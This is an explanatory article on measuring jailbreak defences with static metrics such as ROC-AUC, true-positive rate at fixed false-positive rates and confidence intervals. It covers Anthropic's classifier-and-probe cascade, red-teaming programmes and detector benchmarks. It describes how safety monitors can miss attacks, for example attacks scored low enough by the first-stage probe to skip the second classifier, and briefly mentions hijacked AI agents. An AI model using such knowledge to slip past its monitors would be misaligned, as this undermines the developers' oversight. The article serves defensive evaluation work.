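# Static proxy metrics for jailbreak defences: ROC-AUC, log-space AUROC, TPR at fixed FPR, refusal rate and routed fraction

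## What a jailbreak defence consists of and how it is measured without a live attacker

A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get a large language model to give an answer that its developer meant it to withhold. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines it in a glossary of adversarial machine learning as an attack by the system's user "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". The most serious jailbreaks are those that would yield an answer that helps someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon.

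A jailbreak defence is anything meant to stop a jailbreak attempt from producing a harmful answer. A developer can test one by letting people or programs attack it and change their attempts as they learn how it reacts. Many researchers cannot arrange that, so they score the defence on a fixed collection of recorded attacks and harmless conversations, and report a detection rate, a refusal rate or the area under a curve. These numbers are proxies for how well the defence would hold against a live attacker, because recorded attacks cannot change in response to the defence.

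### The parts of a defence

The first part of a jailbreak defence is the model's own refusal. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and the models refuse most of the plainly worded ones. Jailbreaks exist because this training does not work for every wording, so developers add detectors around the model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has described two generations of a defence that adds such detectors.

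*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents the earlier defence, which has two external classifiers, separate language models that the developer has trained to score text. An input classifier reads the user's prompt. An output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a set threshold. The check can't wait for the complete answer because users of chat systems expect text to appear as the model produces it. The classifiers are named after the "constitution" used to create their training data, a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content in ordinary language. A language model uses this list to generate examples of both kinds. For example, explaining high-school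 chemistry is permitted, while acquiring restricted chemicals is forbidden.

Sharma and colleagues compare layered safeguards to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in the next. This works only if the holes are in different places. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, point out that security researchers routinely recommend stacking without having measured this condition for any pair of safeguards.

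Two classifiers that read the two halves of a conversation separately can miss harm that is only apparent when the halves are read together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks of this kind, in which the prompt and the answer each looked innocent alone. To catch them, the team used an exchange classifier, which reads a user's input together with the model's response. It scores the prompt first, then keeps scoring the response in light of that prompt as the response grows. The existing input classifier could do this without a new training method once it was given both sides, but running it took more compute because a fairly large model now had to read every answer.

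Anthropic offset the added compute with a cascade, in which a small first-stage detector reads all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a second stage that uses more compute. Anthropic compares this to passing a request up to a manager. Because a first-stage flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal, the first stage can flag exchanges quite readily without annoying users. In the first version of the cascade, the first stage was a language model about a third the size of the second-stage classifier.

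In the final version the first stage is a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model being protected. Activations are the long lists of numbers that a language model computes at each of its layers for each token. A linear probe multiplies every one of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score at token t = w · a(t) + b

Here a(t) is the list of activations at token t, w the list of weights and b a constant. The result is a logit, a raw score that a standard function converts into a probability. The probe averages its scores over recent tokens so that a single spike does not cause a harmless answer to be flagged. The protected model already computes the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. For a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model, Cunningham and colleagues put the addition at about 377,000 arithmetic operations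 per token, compared with some 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. A probe works for only one model, because its weights are meaningless when applied to another model's activations.

The complete system works in this order:

1. The model writes its answer while the probe scores the exchange.
2. If the probe's score stays below a routing threshold, no second classifier runs.
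3. If the score passes that threshold, an external classifier reads the exchange as well.
4. The system combines the two logits, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier, and decides on the combined score.

The probe therefore determines what reaches the external classifier, and its score is also combined with the classifier's in the final decision. If the probe scores an attack low enough, the attack never reaches the external classifier, so even a very good classifier can't catch it.

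Alotaibi and Ahmed built a defence from seven parts: a filter for text that the model finds improbable, a statistic that detects unusual tokens, a guard model that sorts prompts and responses into categories, two probes, a system prompt that primes the model to refuse, and a wrapper that runs several slightly altered copies of a prompt and takes a vote. How a part can be measured depends mainly on whether it produces a number. The filter, the statistic and the probes do, and Alotaibi and Ahmed set a cut-off for each. The guard model as they ran it returns only a category, and the system prompt returns nothing, so its effect shows only in the model's answers. Such parts have a detection rate and a false-alarm rate, but no threshold to vary, so they have no ROC curve.

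### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector gives each exchange a score, and the system flags the exchange if its score is above a threshold. A flag may block the answer or, in the first stage of a cascade, send the exchange to the next stage.

A streaming detector scores every token, and in practice the highest score counts as the score for the whole exchange, because a single crossing of the threshold ends the answer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore treat a recorded attack as stopped if the classifier flags it at any point in the response. They note that this may understate how often attacks succeed. For example, a flag near the end of a long answer comes after the user has received most of it.

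Once its threshold is set, a detector can be evaluated on an attack set of recorded jailbreak attempts and a benign set of harmless exchanges. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of the attack set that it flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of the benign set that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it, so a detector's TPR depends on the FPR its user will accept. A deployed detector's operating point is the threshold it uses, together with the resulting TPR and FPR.

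The two Anthropic teams chose that point differently. Cunningham and colleagues mostly fixed the false-positive rate. They set each classifier to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and then compared how many attacks got through. For the first stage of their earlier cascade, they instead chose a threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal tests. Sharma and colleagues had to set two thresholds together, one for an input classifier and one for an output classifier. They tried combinations and kept the one with the highest TPR on their recorded jailbreaks among those that met three limits on false positives. One limit allowed at most half a percentage point of extra flags on multi-turn WildChat conversations.

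Neither rate reflects how rare attacks are. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, 100 of them jailbreak attempts, and its detector has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 0.1%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless exchanges | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | about 1,090 | about 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

The detector catches 90 attacks and raises about 1,000 false alarms. Its precision, the share of flagged exchanges that really are attacks, is 90 out of 1,090, or about 8%. If p is the share of attacks in the traffic, the general formula is

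precision = (TPR × p) / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

When p is very small, precision depends mostly on the FPR. In the example, raising the TPR to 100% would increase precision only from 8% to 9%, while cutting the FPR tenfold, to 0.01%, would increase it to 47%. This is why work on jailbreak detectors deals with false-positive rates of 0.1% and below, a range that can be ignored in many other uses of classifiers.

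The same arithmetic makes precision on a test set misleading. On a set of 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless exchanges, the same detector would flag 900 attacks and one harmless exchange, and its precision would be 99.9% only because the mixture had changed. TPR and FPR don't depend on the mixture, because each is calculated on attacks alone or harmless exchanges alone, though each still depends on which ones the set contains. Plain accuracy, the share of all exchanges classified correctly, is also misleading. On the example's original traffic, the detector scores 99.9%, while one that never flagged anything would score 99.99%.

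Whether a precision of 8% is tolerable depends on what the system does with flagged exchanges. If it refuses them all, it refuses about eleven harmless exchanges for each attack. If it sends them to a second stage, that stage receives 1,090 exchanges instead of a million, and 8% of them are attacks instead of 0.01%. A second classifier that caught 90% of the attacks it received and flagged 1% of the rest would flag 81 attacks and about 10 harmless exchanges. This estimate is slightly optimistic, because the harmless exchanges that reach the second stage are those the first stage found suspicious, and the second classifier may well flag more than 1% of them.

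### Recorded attacks and live attackers

All of these rates can be computed by static evaluation, which scores a defence on a fixed, previously recorded set of attacks and harmless exchanges. In live red-teaming, attackers query the defended system and change their attempts in response. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), which studies the related problem of malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads, makes the same distinction: static attackers use templates without observing the deployed defence, while adaptive attackers observe how that defence behaves and revise their attacks accordingly.

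The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* lists static evaluation and live red-teaming among the kinds of evidence a developer might gather, along with automated attacks by AI systems, and notes that red-teamers can attack the whole defence or one component. A static evaluation counts exchanges, whereas the live tests by Cunningham and colleagues counted attack strategies. A strategy qualified as a high-risk vulnerability only if it drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

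A static set can contain attacks written by people. Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 earlier exchanges from human red-teamers, and kept only those from people whose work had never entered the training data. Sharma and colleagues instead built attack prompts by combining known techniques and text transformations, and held out 5,681 whose components had not been used in training. They also discarded any prompt that failed to draw a harmful answer from a model without safeguards, because blocking an attack that would have failed anyway is little evidence that a defence works.

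In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that defences should be tested against adaptive attackers, but note that researchers commonly reuse fixed sets of known attacks and that large-scale human testing is expensive. In the testing programme for the first Constitutional Classifiers paper, Sharma and colleagues received 800 applications, invited 405 people based on their experience and ethical judgement, estimated that 183 of them were active, and paid out $95,000. The later programme offered up to $35,000 for a single successful strategy.

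Besides money, testing with live attackers requires access to the defended system and, for grading, a model without safeguards to show what a full answer would have looked like. Few groups outside the large developers have such a model for dangerous subjects. Developers may also treat the design of their safeguards as a commercial secret, which the AI Security Institute accepts as a reason not to share every detail with every party. A successful attack on a weapons question also produces an answer that nobody should pass around. Sharma and colleagues limited their red-teamers to questions whose answers would not be dangerous in themselves.

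Groups that can hire red-teamers use static sets as well. Cunningham and colleagues compared training losses, layers and averaging windows for their probe by running each variant against the same recorded exchanges, because a separate campaign with human attackers for every variant would have been impractical. They also warn that relying on synthetic benchmarks alone can lead developers to overfit to a limited set of cases, and they want regular human red-teaming alongside. In the earlier project by Sharma and colleagues, red-teamers attacked a prototype that refused far too much ordinary traffic for real use, while the evidence for the improved, deployable classifiers came from recorded and generated attacks. Sharma and colleagues say that the results for one improved version may not be fully representative, because no red-teamer had tried to break it.

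A group with a good recorded set and no live attackers can still compute every rate defined above. It is harder to know which of these static metrics can stand in for robustness, and for which claims. The group can use the recorded set to show that one probe catches more of the recorded attacks than another at the same FPR, but it needs a separate argument to show that the better probe would also hold out longer against a person who has studied it.

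## ROC-AUC: how well a detector ranks attacks above harmless exchanges

A detector that produces scores has a true-positive rate (TPR) and a false-positive rate (FPR) at each threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs, with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical axis. Engineers developed the method during the Second World War to evaluate radar and other sensors, as Beam (2023) recounts in *Resolving power*. ROC-AUC, also called AUROC or AUC, is the area under this curve. Papers on jailbreak detectors often report it as a main result. For example, *JailDAM* (2025) reports it for a detector that protects models that take both images and text.

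### Building the curve

Suppose a detector scores four recorded attacks at 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and five harmless exchanges at 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. Lowering a threshold from above every score traces the ROC curve.

| Threshold | Attacks flagged | Harmless exchanges flagged | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 5 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0 | 25% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 2 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
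| 0.65 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.50 | 3 | 1 | 75% | 20% |
| 0.35 | 3 | 2 | 75% | 40% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 2 | 100% | 40% |
| 0.00 | 4 | 5 | 100% | 100% |

Whenever the threshold drops past an attack's score, the curve goes up by a quarter, because there are four attacks. Whenever it drops past a harmless exchange's score, the curve goes right by a fifth. The result is a staircase from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Under it are five strips, each 0.2 wide, with heights of 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1 and 1, so the area is 0.2 × 4.25 = 0.85. With thousands of exchanges the steps become too small to see, and the area is an integral:

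ROC-AUC = ∫ TPR d(FPR), from FPR = 0 to FPR = 1

A perfect detector scores every attack above every harmless exchange, so its curve goes straight up to (0, 1) and then across, and the area under it is 1. A detector that assigns scores at random flags about the same share of attacks and harmless exchanges at any threshold, so its curve is the diagonal and the area under it is 0.5.

The area also equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack outscores a randomly chosen harmless exchange, with ties counting as half. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the attack scores higher in 17 of them, which again gives 0.85. The two definitions agree because each strip under the curve belongs to one harmless exchange, and the strip's height is the share of attacks that outscore it. Beam illustrates this with people's heights. A classifier that used height alone to tell men from women would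 have an area of about 0.91, because a random man is taller than a random woman about nine times out of ten.

### What the area does not depend on

Computing ROC-AUC doesn't require choosing a threshold, so it suits researchers who don't know what false-positive rate their detector's users will accept.

The share of attacks in the test set doesn't affect the area either. If the five harmless exchanges in the example became fifty, with the same spread of scores, the strips would be thinner and more numerous but the area would stay at 0.85. Like the TPR and FPR, the area still depends on which attacks and harmless exchanges are in the test set, and superficial differences between the two groups can inflate it.

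ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Meisner, Carone and colleagues note in *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* (2019) that any increasing transformation of the scores leaves the ROC curve and the area under it unchanged. A probe's logits therefore have the same ROC-AUC as the probabilities computed from them, and a researcher can compare the probe with an external classifier that scores on a different scale. This applies only to a detector's final score. In Anthropic's cascade, which adds the weighted logits of a probe and a classifier, rescaling one of them before adding could change the order of the sums.

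ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't show where to put the threshold or whether a threshold chosen on one kind of traffic will produce the same FPR on another.

### Two detectors in the wrong order

Two invented detectors, A and B, have ROC curves with different shapes. Detector A gives 60% of attacks a higher score than any harmless exchange, but can't distinguish the other 40% from harmless exchanges. Its curve goes straight up from (0, 0) to (0, 0.6), then runs in a straight line to (1, 1). Detector B scores every attack within the range of the top fifth of harmless exchanges, but can't separate the two inside that range. Its curve rises in a straight line from (0, 0) to (0.2, 1), then stays flat to (1, 1).

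Counting pairs gives the areas. For A, 60% of attacks rank above every harmless exchange and the other 40% rank above half of them, so the area is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80. For B, every attack ranks above 80% of the harmless exchanges and above half of the rest, so the area is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90.

| FPR | Attacks caught by A | Attacks caught by B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 60% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 60.4% | 5% |
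| 5% | 62% | 25% |
| 13% | 65.2% | 65% |
| 20% | 68% | 100% |

B has the larger area, but it catches more attacks than A only at false-positive rates above about 13%. To catch the 60% of attacks that A catches with no false positives, B would have to flag 12% of harmless exchanges, which is too many for a detector that refuses conversations. B might still work as the first stage of a cascade, because it could send every attack to the next stage along with only a fifth of the harmless traffic. A would have to send all traffic to catch every attack.

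### The argument from low false-positive rates

The case against ROC-AUC assumes that deployed defences tolerate very few false alarms, as with the 0.1% limit that Cunningham and colleagues used. In *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?*, Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl (2023) put the limit for makers of anti-virus software even lower, at around 0.01% or below, based on discussions with experts. The assumption is sound for any detector whose flag ends a conversation, but weaker for the first stage of a cascade.

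The second premise is that nearly all of the area lies elsewhere. ROC-AUC is the equally weighted average of TPR over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, so the range from 0 to 0.1% contributes at most 0.001. A detector that catches no attacks in that range and every attack beyond it has an area of 0.999, while a perfect detector has an area of 1. Half of the horizontal axis covers thresholds at which the detector would flag more than half of all harmless exchanges.

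The nine-exchange example shows the effect of equal weighting. A harmless exchange ranks just above an attack in two places, with scores of 0.70 and 0.60 in the first pair and 0.40 and 0.30 in the second. Swapping the scores in either pair raises the area by 1/20, to 0.90. But only the first swap helps a developer who can't accept any false alarms, because it raises the share of attacks caught at zero FPR from 50% to 75%, while the second leaves it at 50%.

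It follows that the area can put detectors in the wrong order for deployment. It need not do so, because the order reverses only if the curves cross, and whether real detectors behave like A and B is an empirical matter. Meta has published one case in which they do. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, tested three versions of PromptGuard, a small classifier that looks for known jailbreak techniques in a model's input. On English prompts they found:

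| Detector | ROC-AUC | Attacks caught at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 1 | 0.987 | 21.2% |
| PromptGuard 2, 86 million parameters | 0.98 | 97.5% |
| PromptGuard 2, 22 million parameters | 0.995 | 88.7% |

The version with the smallest area catches the most attacks. PromptGuard 1 resembles detector B. Its curve starts low, so it must have climbed to at least 85% by an FPR of 5% for the area to reach 0.987. The larger PromptGuard 2 resembles detector A, with a few attacks scoring well within the range of harmless prompts. Meta ran this comparison of its own products on a private benchmark, so outsiders can't check the exact figures. Still, the difference between 21% and 97% is too large to be noise in a test set of any reasonable size. Someone who looked only at the areas would have seen no reason to replace the old model with the larger new one.

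### From privacy attacks to jailbreak detectors

Much of the current criticism of ROC-AUC goes back to privacy research. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) studied attacks that guess whether a particular record was in a model's training data. In this setting the attacker runs the detector, and a true positive is a training record that the attacker correctly identifies. Researchers had been rating such attacks by accuracy or ROC-AUC.

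Carlini and colleagues objected that an average is the wrong measure of a security failure. They imagined one attack that identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, and another that is right 50.05% of the time for any user. The two have the same average accuracy, but only the first seriously violates anyone's privacy. They put the area under the first attack's ROC curve at about 51%. Calculating it as the share of pairs ranked correctly gives even less, 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.5 = 0.5005, which is almost indistinguishable from chance.

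Carlini and colleagues found the same problem in published attacks. One of the simplest guesses that a record was in the training data if the model makes a small error on it. Against an image classifier, this attack was right about 60% of the time on a balanced set, but it did no better than chance at any FPR below 20%. At an FPR of 0.1%, it identified no training records. A different attack, with an accuracy of only 53.5%, identified 2.2% of them at the same FPR. Carlini and colleagues recommended reporting the TPR at a low FPR instead, as other areas of computer security already did.

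The analogy with jailbreaks holds for false alarms but only partly for misses. A privacy attack succeeds if it exposes a few people with certainty, but a jailbreak defence that reliably stops 60% of attacks lets through the other 40%, and a user who finds one of those can reuse it. Detector A is far better than B at low false-positive rates, but that alone doesn't make it a good defence.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) apply the critique to jailbreak detectors in *Beyond AUROC*, citing the privacy work. They tested four detectors that read a model's internal signals, on four open models and twelve families of jailbreak. For some families, ROC-AUC was high even though the detector caught few of the attacks at its working threshold. They propose reporting the detection rate for each family at a low FPR as the main result, with ROC-AUC as a secondary measure of ranking. A single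 ROC-AUC for all families would hide such gaps even more, since a family that makes up 5% of the attacks can lower it by at most 0.05.

### When the area is good enough

ROC-AUC ranks two detectors correctly whenever one's curve lies above the other's everywhere, which is one argument for using it. The higher curve then has both the larger area and the higher TPR at every FPR. But the areas alone don't show whether the curves cross. A researcher has to plot them, and on an ordinary plot the range of FPRs below 0.1% is about as wide as the printed axis line. Once researchers have enlarged that corner enough to check for a crossing, they can read the TPR directly from the plot.

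The other, stronger reply is that the area is stable on small samples. With 1,000 harmless exchanges, an FPR of 0.1% is one exchange, so a single odd conversation can determine the threshold and therefore the measured TPR. The area is calculated from every pair of an attack and a harmless exchange. Beam simulated how well different metrics distinguish two classifiers of similar quality despite sampling noise, and found that ROC-AUC generally did better than the area under the precision-recall curve. The exception was when positives were rare and the search was among classifiers that were already good. Jailbreak detection in deployment fits this exception, though recorded test sets often contain a much larger share of attacks.

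Škvára and colleagues tested the practical consequences in anomaly detection, the task of finding rare, suspicious items among ordinary ones. They ran four standard algorithms on a large collection of benchmark datasets. Averaged over the datasets, ROC-AUC ranked the four algorithms in the same order as most of the metrics that focus on low false-positive rates. They concluded that extreme cases like detector B are probably uncommon.

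ROC-AUC did worse as a way to choose a detector and its settings for a particular dataset. Compared with the best available choice, picking the largest area under the whole curve lost 2.4% of the attainable TPR at an FPR of 1%, while picking the largest area below an FPR of 5% lost only 0.9%. When anomalies made up 5% of the supposedly clean training data, the losses were 5.2% and 1.1%. Choosing by the TPR at exactly 5% FPR, a single point away from the 1% target, lost 4.5% on clean training data, more than choosing by the whole area.

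These losses are modest, and they occur at an FPR ten times higher than the one Cunningham and colleagues used. They support using ROC-AUC to discard weak detectors when data are scarce, but not to choose between two good ones. The choice of metric also matters in training, for instance when a developer looks for the best weights for combining several detectors. In an example that Meisner and colleagues constructed from three medical markers, the weights that maximised ROC-AUC gave a TPR of 24% at an FPR of 20%, while weights chosen for that FPR gave 34%.

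### Precision-recall curves

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, which is another name for the TPR. Some researchers report the area under it alongside ROC-AUC or instead of it. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write the two areas in a form that makes the difference plain:

ROC-AUC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

PR-AUC = 1 − (1 − p) × E[FPR(t) / F(t)]

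Here t is the score of a randomly chosen attack, E is the average over all attacks, p is the share of attacks in the test set, and F(t) is the share of all exchanges that score above t. Dividing by F(t) gives more weight to false positives at high thresholds, where the detector flags few exchanges. The precision-recall area therefore depends heavily on whether the highest-scoring exchanges are attacks.

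But both p and F(t) depend on the mix of the test set. Detectors A and B show how much this matters.

| Share of attacks in the test set | PR-AUC of A | PR-AUC of B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.976 | 0.978 |
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| 1% | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| 0.01% | 0.60 | 0.0005 |

The detectors and their ROC-AUCs, 0.80 and 0.90, are the same in every row. On a set made up mostly of attacks, B even has the higher precision-recall area. A precision-recall area means little unless the paper also gives the share of attacks, and areas from papers with different shares can't be compared. Škvára and colleagues left the metric out of their experiments partly for this reason.

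McDermott and colleagues argue that the choice between ROC-AUC and the precision-recall area should depend on which errors do more harm, not on how rare positive cases (here, attacks) are. They found 424 publications claiming that the precision-recall area is better when positives are rare, 167 of them without a citation. They recommend it where false positives are the worse error, and ROC-AUC where misses are, because users who fear misses will set low thresholds. Jailbreak defence doesn't fit either case neatly. Missing a weapons question may do far more harm than wrongly refusing one, but the volume of harmless traffic still forces developers to keep the threshold high.

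Precision also depends on which harmless exchanges the test set contains. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined detectors of AI agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.879, but with attacks at 2% of the data and a threshold meant to catch 80% of them, it raised about twelve false alerts for every true one. The mix of harmless cases affected precision as much as the rarity of attacks did, so calculating precision in deployment requires harmless traffic that resembles real traffic, as well as the true attack rate.

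## True-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate

The true-positive rate (TPR) at a fixed false-positive rate (FPR) is the fraction of attacks a detector catches when it wrongly flags a set fraction of harmless inputs. It is useful to developers who can tolerate only a limited number of false alarms. Papers write it as "TPR at 0.1% FPR" or "TPR@FPR=0.001", and it is the height of the ROC curve at that FPR.

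### Setting the threshold

The measurement takes five steps:

1. Choose the highest tolerable FPR, α, before looking at any results.
2. Score a benign calibration set and find the threshold that only a share α of its exchanges exceed.
3. Freeze the threshold.
4. Count the share of the attack set that scores above it. This is the TPR.
5. Count the share of a separate benign set that scores above it. This is the realised FPR, which may differ from α.

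With 11,000 calibration exchanges and a limit of 0.1%, 11 exchanges may score above the threshold, so the threshold is the twelfth-highest score.

This metric measures roughly what a deployer wants to know. Someone who runs a chat service knows roughly how many harmless conversations it handles and how many wrong refusals its users will tolerate. If they will tolerate 1,000 wrong refusals in 1,000,000 harmless conversations, the false-positive limit is 0.1%. The deployer also has to choose a single threshold from a finite sample of harmless traffic, as in steps 2 and 3.

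Step 5 needs fresh exchanges because the threshold is set to make the FPR on the calibration set equal α, so that FPR doesn't show how well the threshold suits other traffic. In *SALLIE*, Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) tested a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of known malicious and harmless prompts. They chose its thresholds to keep the FPR at or below 0.1% on a validation set with more than 15,000 harmless examples, then froze them. On the test set, the version built on Gemma 3 flagged 6% of harmless texts, sixty times the limit. Most of these false alarms came from two sources of harmless text, so the cause was a change in the data rather than chance.

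The same rule applies to anything else a researcher tunes. When Cunningham and colleagues compared combinations of classifiers, they chose each pair's weights to minimise successful attacks on the test set itself. They found that equal weights did almost as well for their best pair, so the tuning probably gained little there, but tuning twenty settings this way could make a detector look considerably better than it is. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) describes a stricter procedure, which fixes the candidate thresholds and the limits on false positives before the final test and sets the threshold using only data from known sources. On a second split of the data, it recomputes only the threshold, using the same method.

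Even with clean separation, an observed rate of 0.1% doesn't keep the true rate below 0.1%. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) makes this point about the obvious way of setting a threshold, and proposes a safer one. If m of n calibration exchanges score above the threshold, and no scores tie, then

probability that the true FPR exceeds α = P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ m)

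If 11 of 11,000 exchanges score above the threshold, the observed false-positive rate equals the 0.1% limit, but the true rate has a 58% probability of exceeding it. To bring that probability below 5%, the researcher can let only five exchanges score above the threshold, an observed rate of 0.045%, which lowers the TPR.

*Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes that guaranteeing an FPR limit also requires a minimum sample size. With n harmless exchanges, the strictest threshold the data can supply is the highest benign score, and its true FPR exceeds the limit α with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. For a limit of 0.1%, this probability falls below 5% only when n reaches 2,995. If a group has fewer harmless exchanges, its data can't guarantee an FPR of 0.1% at 95% confidence, whatever the detector.

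### Two detectors that change places

The result can depend heavily on the chosen FPR. Take two invented detectors, C and D:

| Detector | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| C | 70% | 70% |
| D | 40% | 90% |

At a 0.1% false-positive rate, C's TPR is 30 points higher than D's, but at 1%, D's is 20 points higher. Raising the rate from 0.1% to 1% adds 9,000 false alarms per million harmless exchanges. This increases D's TPR by 50 points but leaves C's unchanged, because the 30% of attacks that C misses score below the top 1% of harmless exchanges. As with detectors A and B, C suits a system that refuses flagged conversations, and D may suit the first stage of a cascade.

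Choosing the FPR comes first in the procedure because a researcher who picked it after seeing both columns could make either detector look better. Reporting the TPR at two or three FPRs takes almost no extra work and shows readers how steep the curve is.

Real detectors can be nearly as steep as D. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) reports results for LlamaGuard, a guard model that labels text safe or unsafe, on ToxicChat, a collection of user prompts. LlamaGuard normally outputs only the label, but subtracting its logit for "safe" from its logit for "unsafe" gives a score whose threshold can be varied. It caught 90.9% of toxic prompts at an FPR of 10%, 49.7% at 1%, 5.3% at 0.1% and 1.4% at 0.01%. The results at the two lowest FPRs depend on very few harmless prompts. The training half of ToxicChat has 4,698, and if the test half is about as large, 0.1% of it is four or five prompts and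 0.01% is less than one.

Small differences in ROC-AUC can also correspond to larger differences in TPR at a fixed FPR. In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) compared probes that read many layers of a model with probes that read one, on nine open models and seven safety benchmarks. Their multi-layer probe had an average ROC-AUC only 0.014 above that of the best single-layer probe, but its TPR was 7.9 points higher at an FPR of 3%. They attribute the high average ROC-AUCs to easy prompts that can be classified by their wording.

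### How many false alarms the threshold rests on

With 11,000 benign exchanges, an FPR of 0.1% means 11 false alarms. Counts of rare, independent events roughly follow a Poisson distribution, so a count of 11 has a 95% confidence interval of about 5.5 to 19.7, which corresponds to a true FPR of about 0.05% to 0.18%. The relative error shrinks only with the square root of the count, so 100 false alarms in 100,000 exchanges would narrow the interval to about 0.08% to 0.12%.

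The true FPR can be above zero even when a test set produces no false alarms. If the true FPR is p, the chance of seeing none in n exchanges is about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. With no false alarms in 3,000 exchanges, the 95% upper bound is therefore 3/3,000, or 0.1%. Azov and colleagues report exact (Clopper-Pearson) bounds of this kind wherever they observed no errors. Their test set has about 1,000 harmless inputs, so even with no false alarms the upper bound would be 0.3%, three times the limit they had set.

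Published thresholds are sometimes based on less data. *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) calibrates on 450 benign queries, and 1% of those is only four or five queries. Its detector combines three signals and flags a query if any one passes its threshold. With each signal set to an FPR of 5%, the combined FPR was about 14%. Dividing each signal's FPR limit by three keeps the combined rate within 5% on the calibration queries, but each threshold then depends on only the seven or eight highest scores.

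The steeper the ROC curve, the more uncertainty in the FPR adds to uncertainty in the TPR. Suppose C's curve is flat between 0.05% and 1%, while D's TPR rises evenly with the logarithm of the FPR, by 50 points for each tenfold increase. If the threshold's true FPR is somewhere between 0.05% and 0.18%, C still catches 70% of attacks, but D could catch anywhere from 25% to 53%. Using a set of 1,000 attacks adds an error of about 3 points in either direction for both detectors. A researcher studying D would learn more from extra harmless conversations than from extra attacks, and harmless conversations are usually easier to get.

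Tehabsim and colleagues found a more extreme case. On Llama 2, one detector caught 11.4% of a family of 500 attack prompts at a realised FPR of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. Those rates correspond to 27 and 38 false alarms on the 500 harmless prompts. The attacks' scores were so close together that a small change in the threshold was enough to catch them all. A single TPR for that family would be nearly meaningless without an interval.

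A bootstrap can combine both sources of error in one interval. The researcher resamples the calibration set with replacement, keeping its size the same, and sets a new threshold from the resampled set. They then resample the attack set in the same way and compute the TPR at the new threshold. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the TPRs form the interval. Resampling only the attacks and keeping the threshold fixed would give D an interval of about 37% to 43% and leave out most of the uncertainty.

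The narrower interval, calculated at a fixed threshold, suits a detector that is already running with that threshold. A claim about "TPR at 0.1% FPR" needs an interval calculated at a fixed FPR. *pROC*, an article about a software package for ROC analysis, gives both kinds for a medical test. The interval for the TPR is 26.0% to 54.0% at a fixed threshold and 32.8% to 68.8% at a fixed FPR of 10%. The article also recommends 10,000 repetitions for a fair estimate of the second significant digit, since 2,000 give only the first.

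The bootstrap assumes that the exchanges are independent, but attacks by the same red-teamer tend to resemble each other. Resampling whole red-teamers or whole attack families, rather than single prompts, keeps the interval from being too narrow. The bootstrap fails on a benign set with no false alarms, because no resample can contain one, so an exact bound is needed instead. The interval applies only to further attacks of the kinds already in the set, a limitation that Tehabsim and colleagues acknowledge in their own results.

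### Reasoning raises accuracy and lowers detection

The answer to a design question can depend on the chosen FPR. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) asked whether a language model used as a detector should write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. They ran each model with reasoning on, where it wrote an analysis and then a label of "Safe" or "Unsafe", and with reasoning off, where it gave only the label. In both modes, the score was the probability of "Unsafe" relative to "Safe".

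They tested general-purpose models, models built to reason, and a version of Llama 3 8B that they had fine-tuned on safety data with written reasoning. The benchmarks contained harmful and harmless prompts and responses. They repeated the comparison on a second task, detecting answers that a source document doesn't support. The fine-tuned safety model gave these averages:

| Measure | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
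|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the default threshold | 80.6% | 76.9% |
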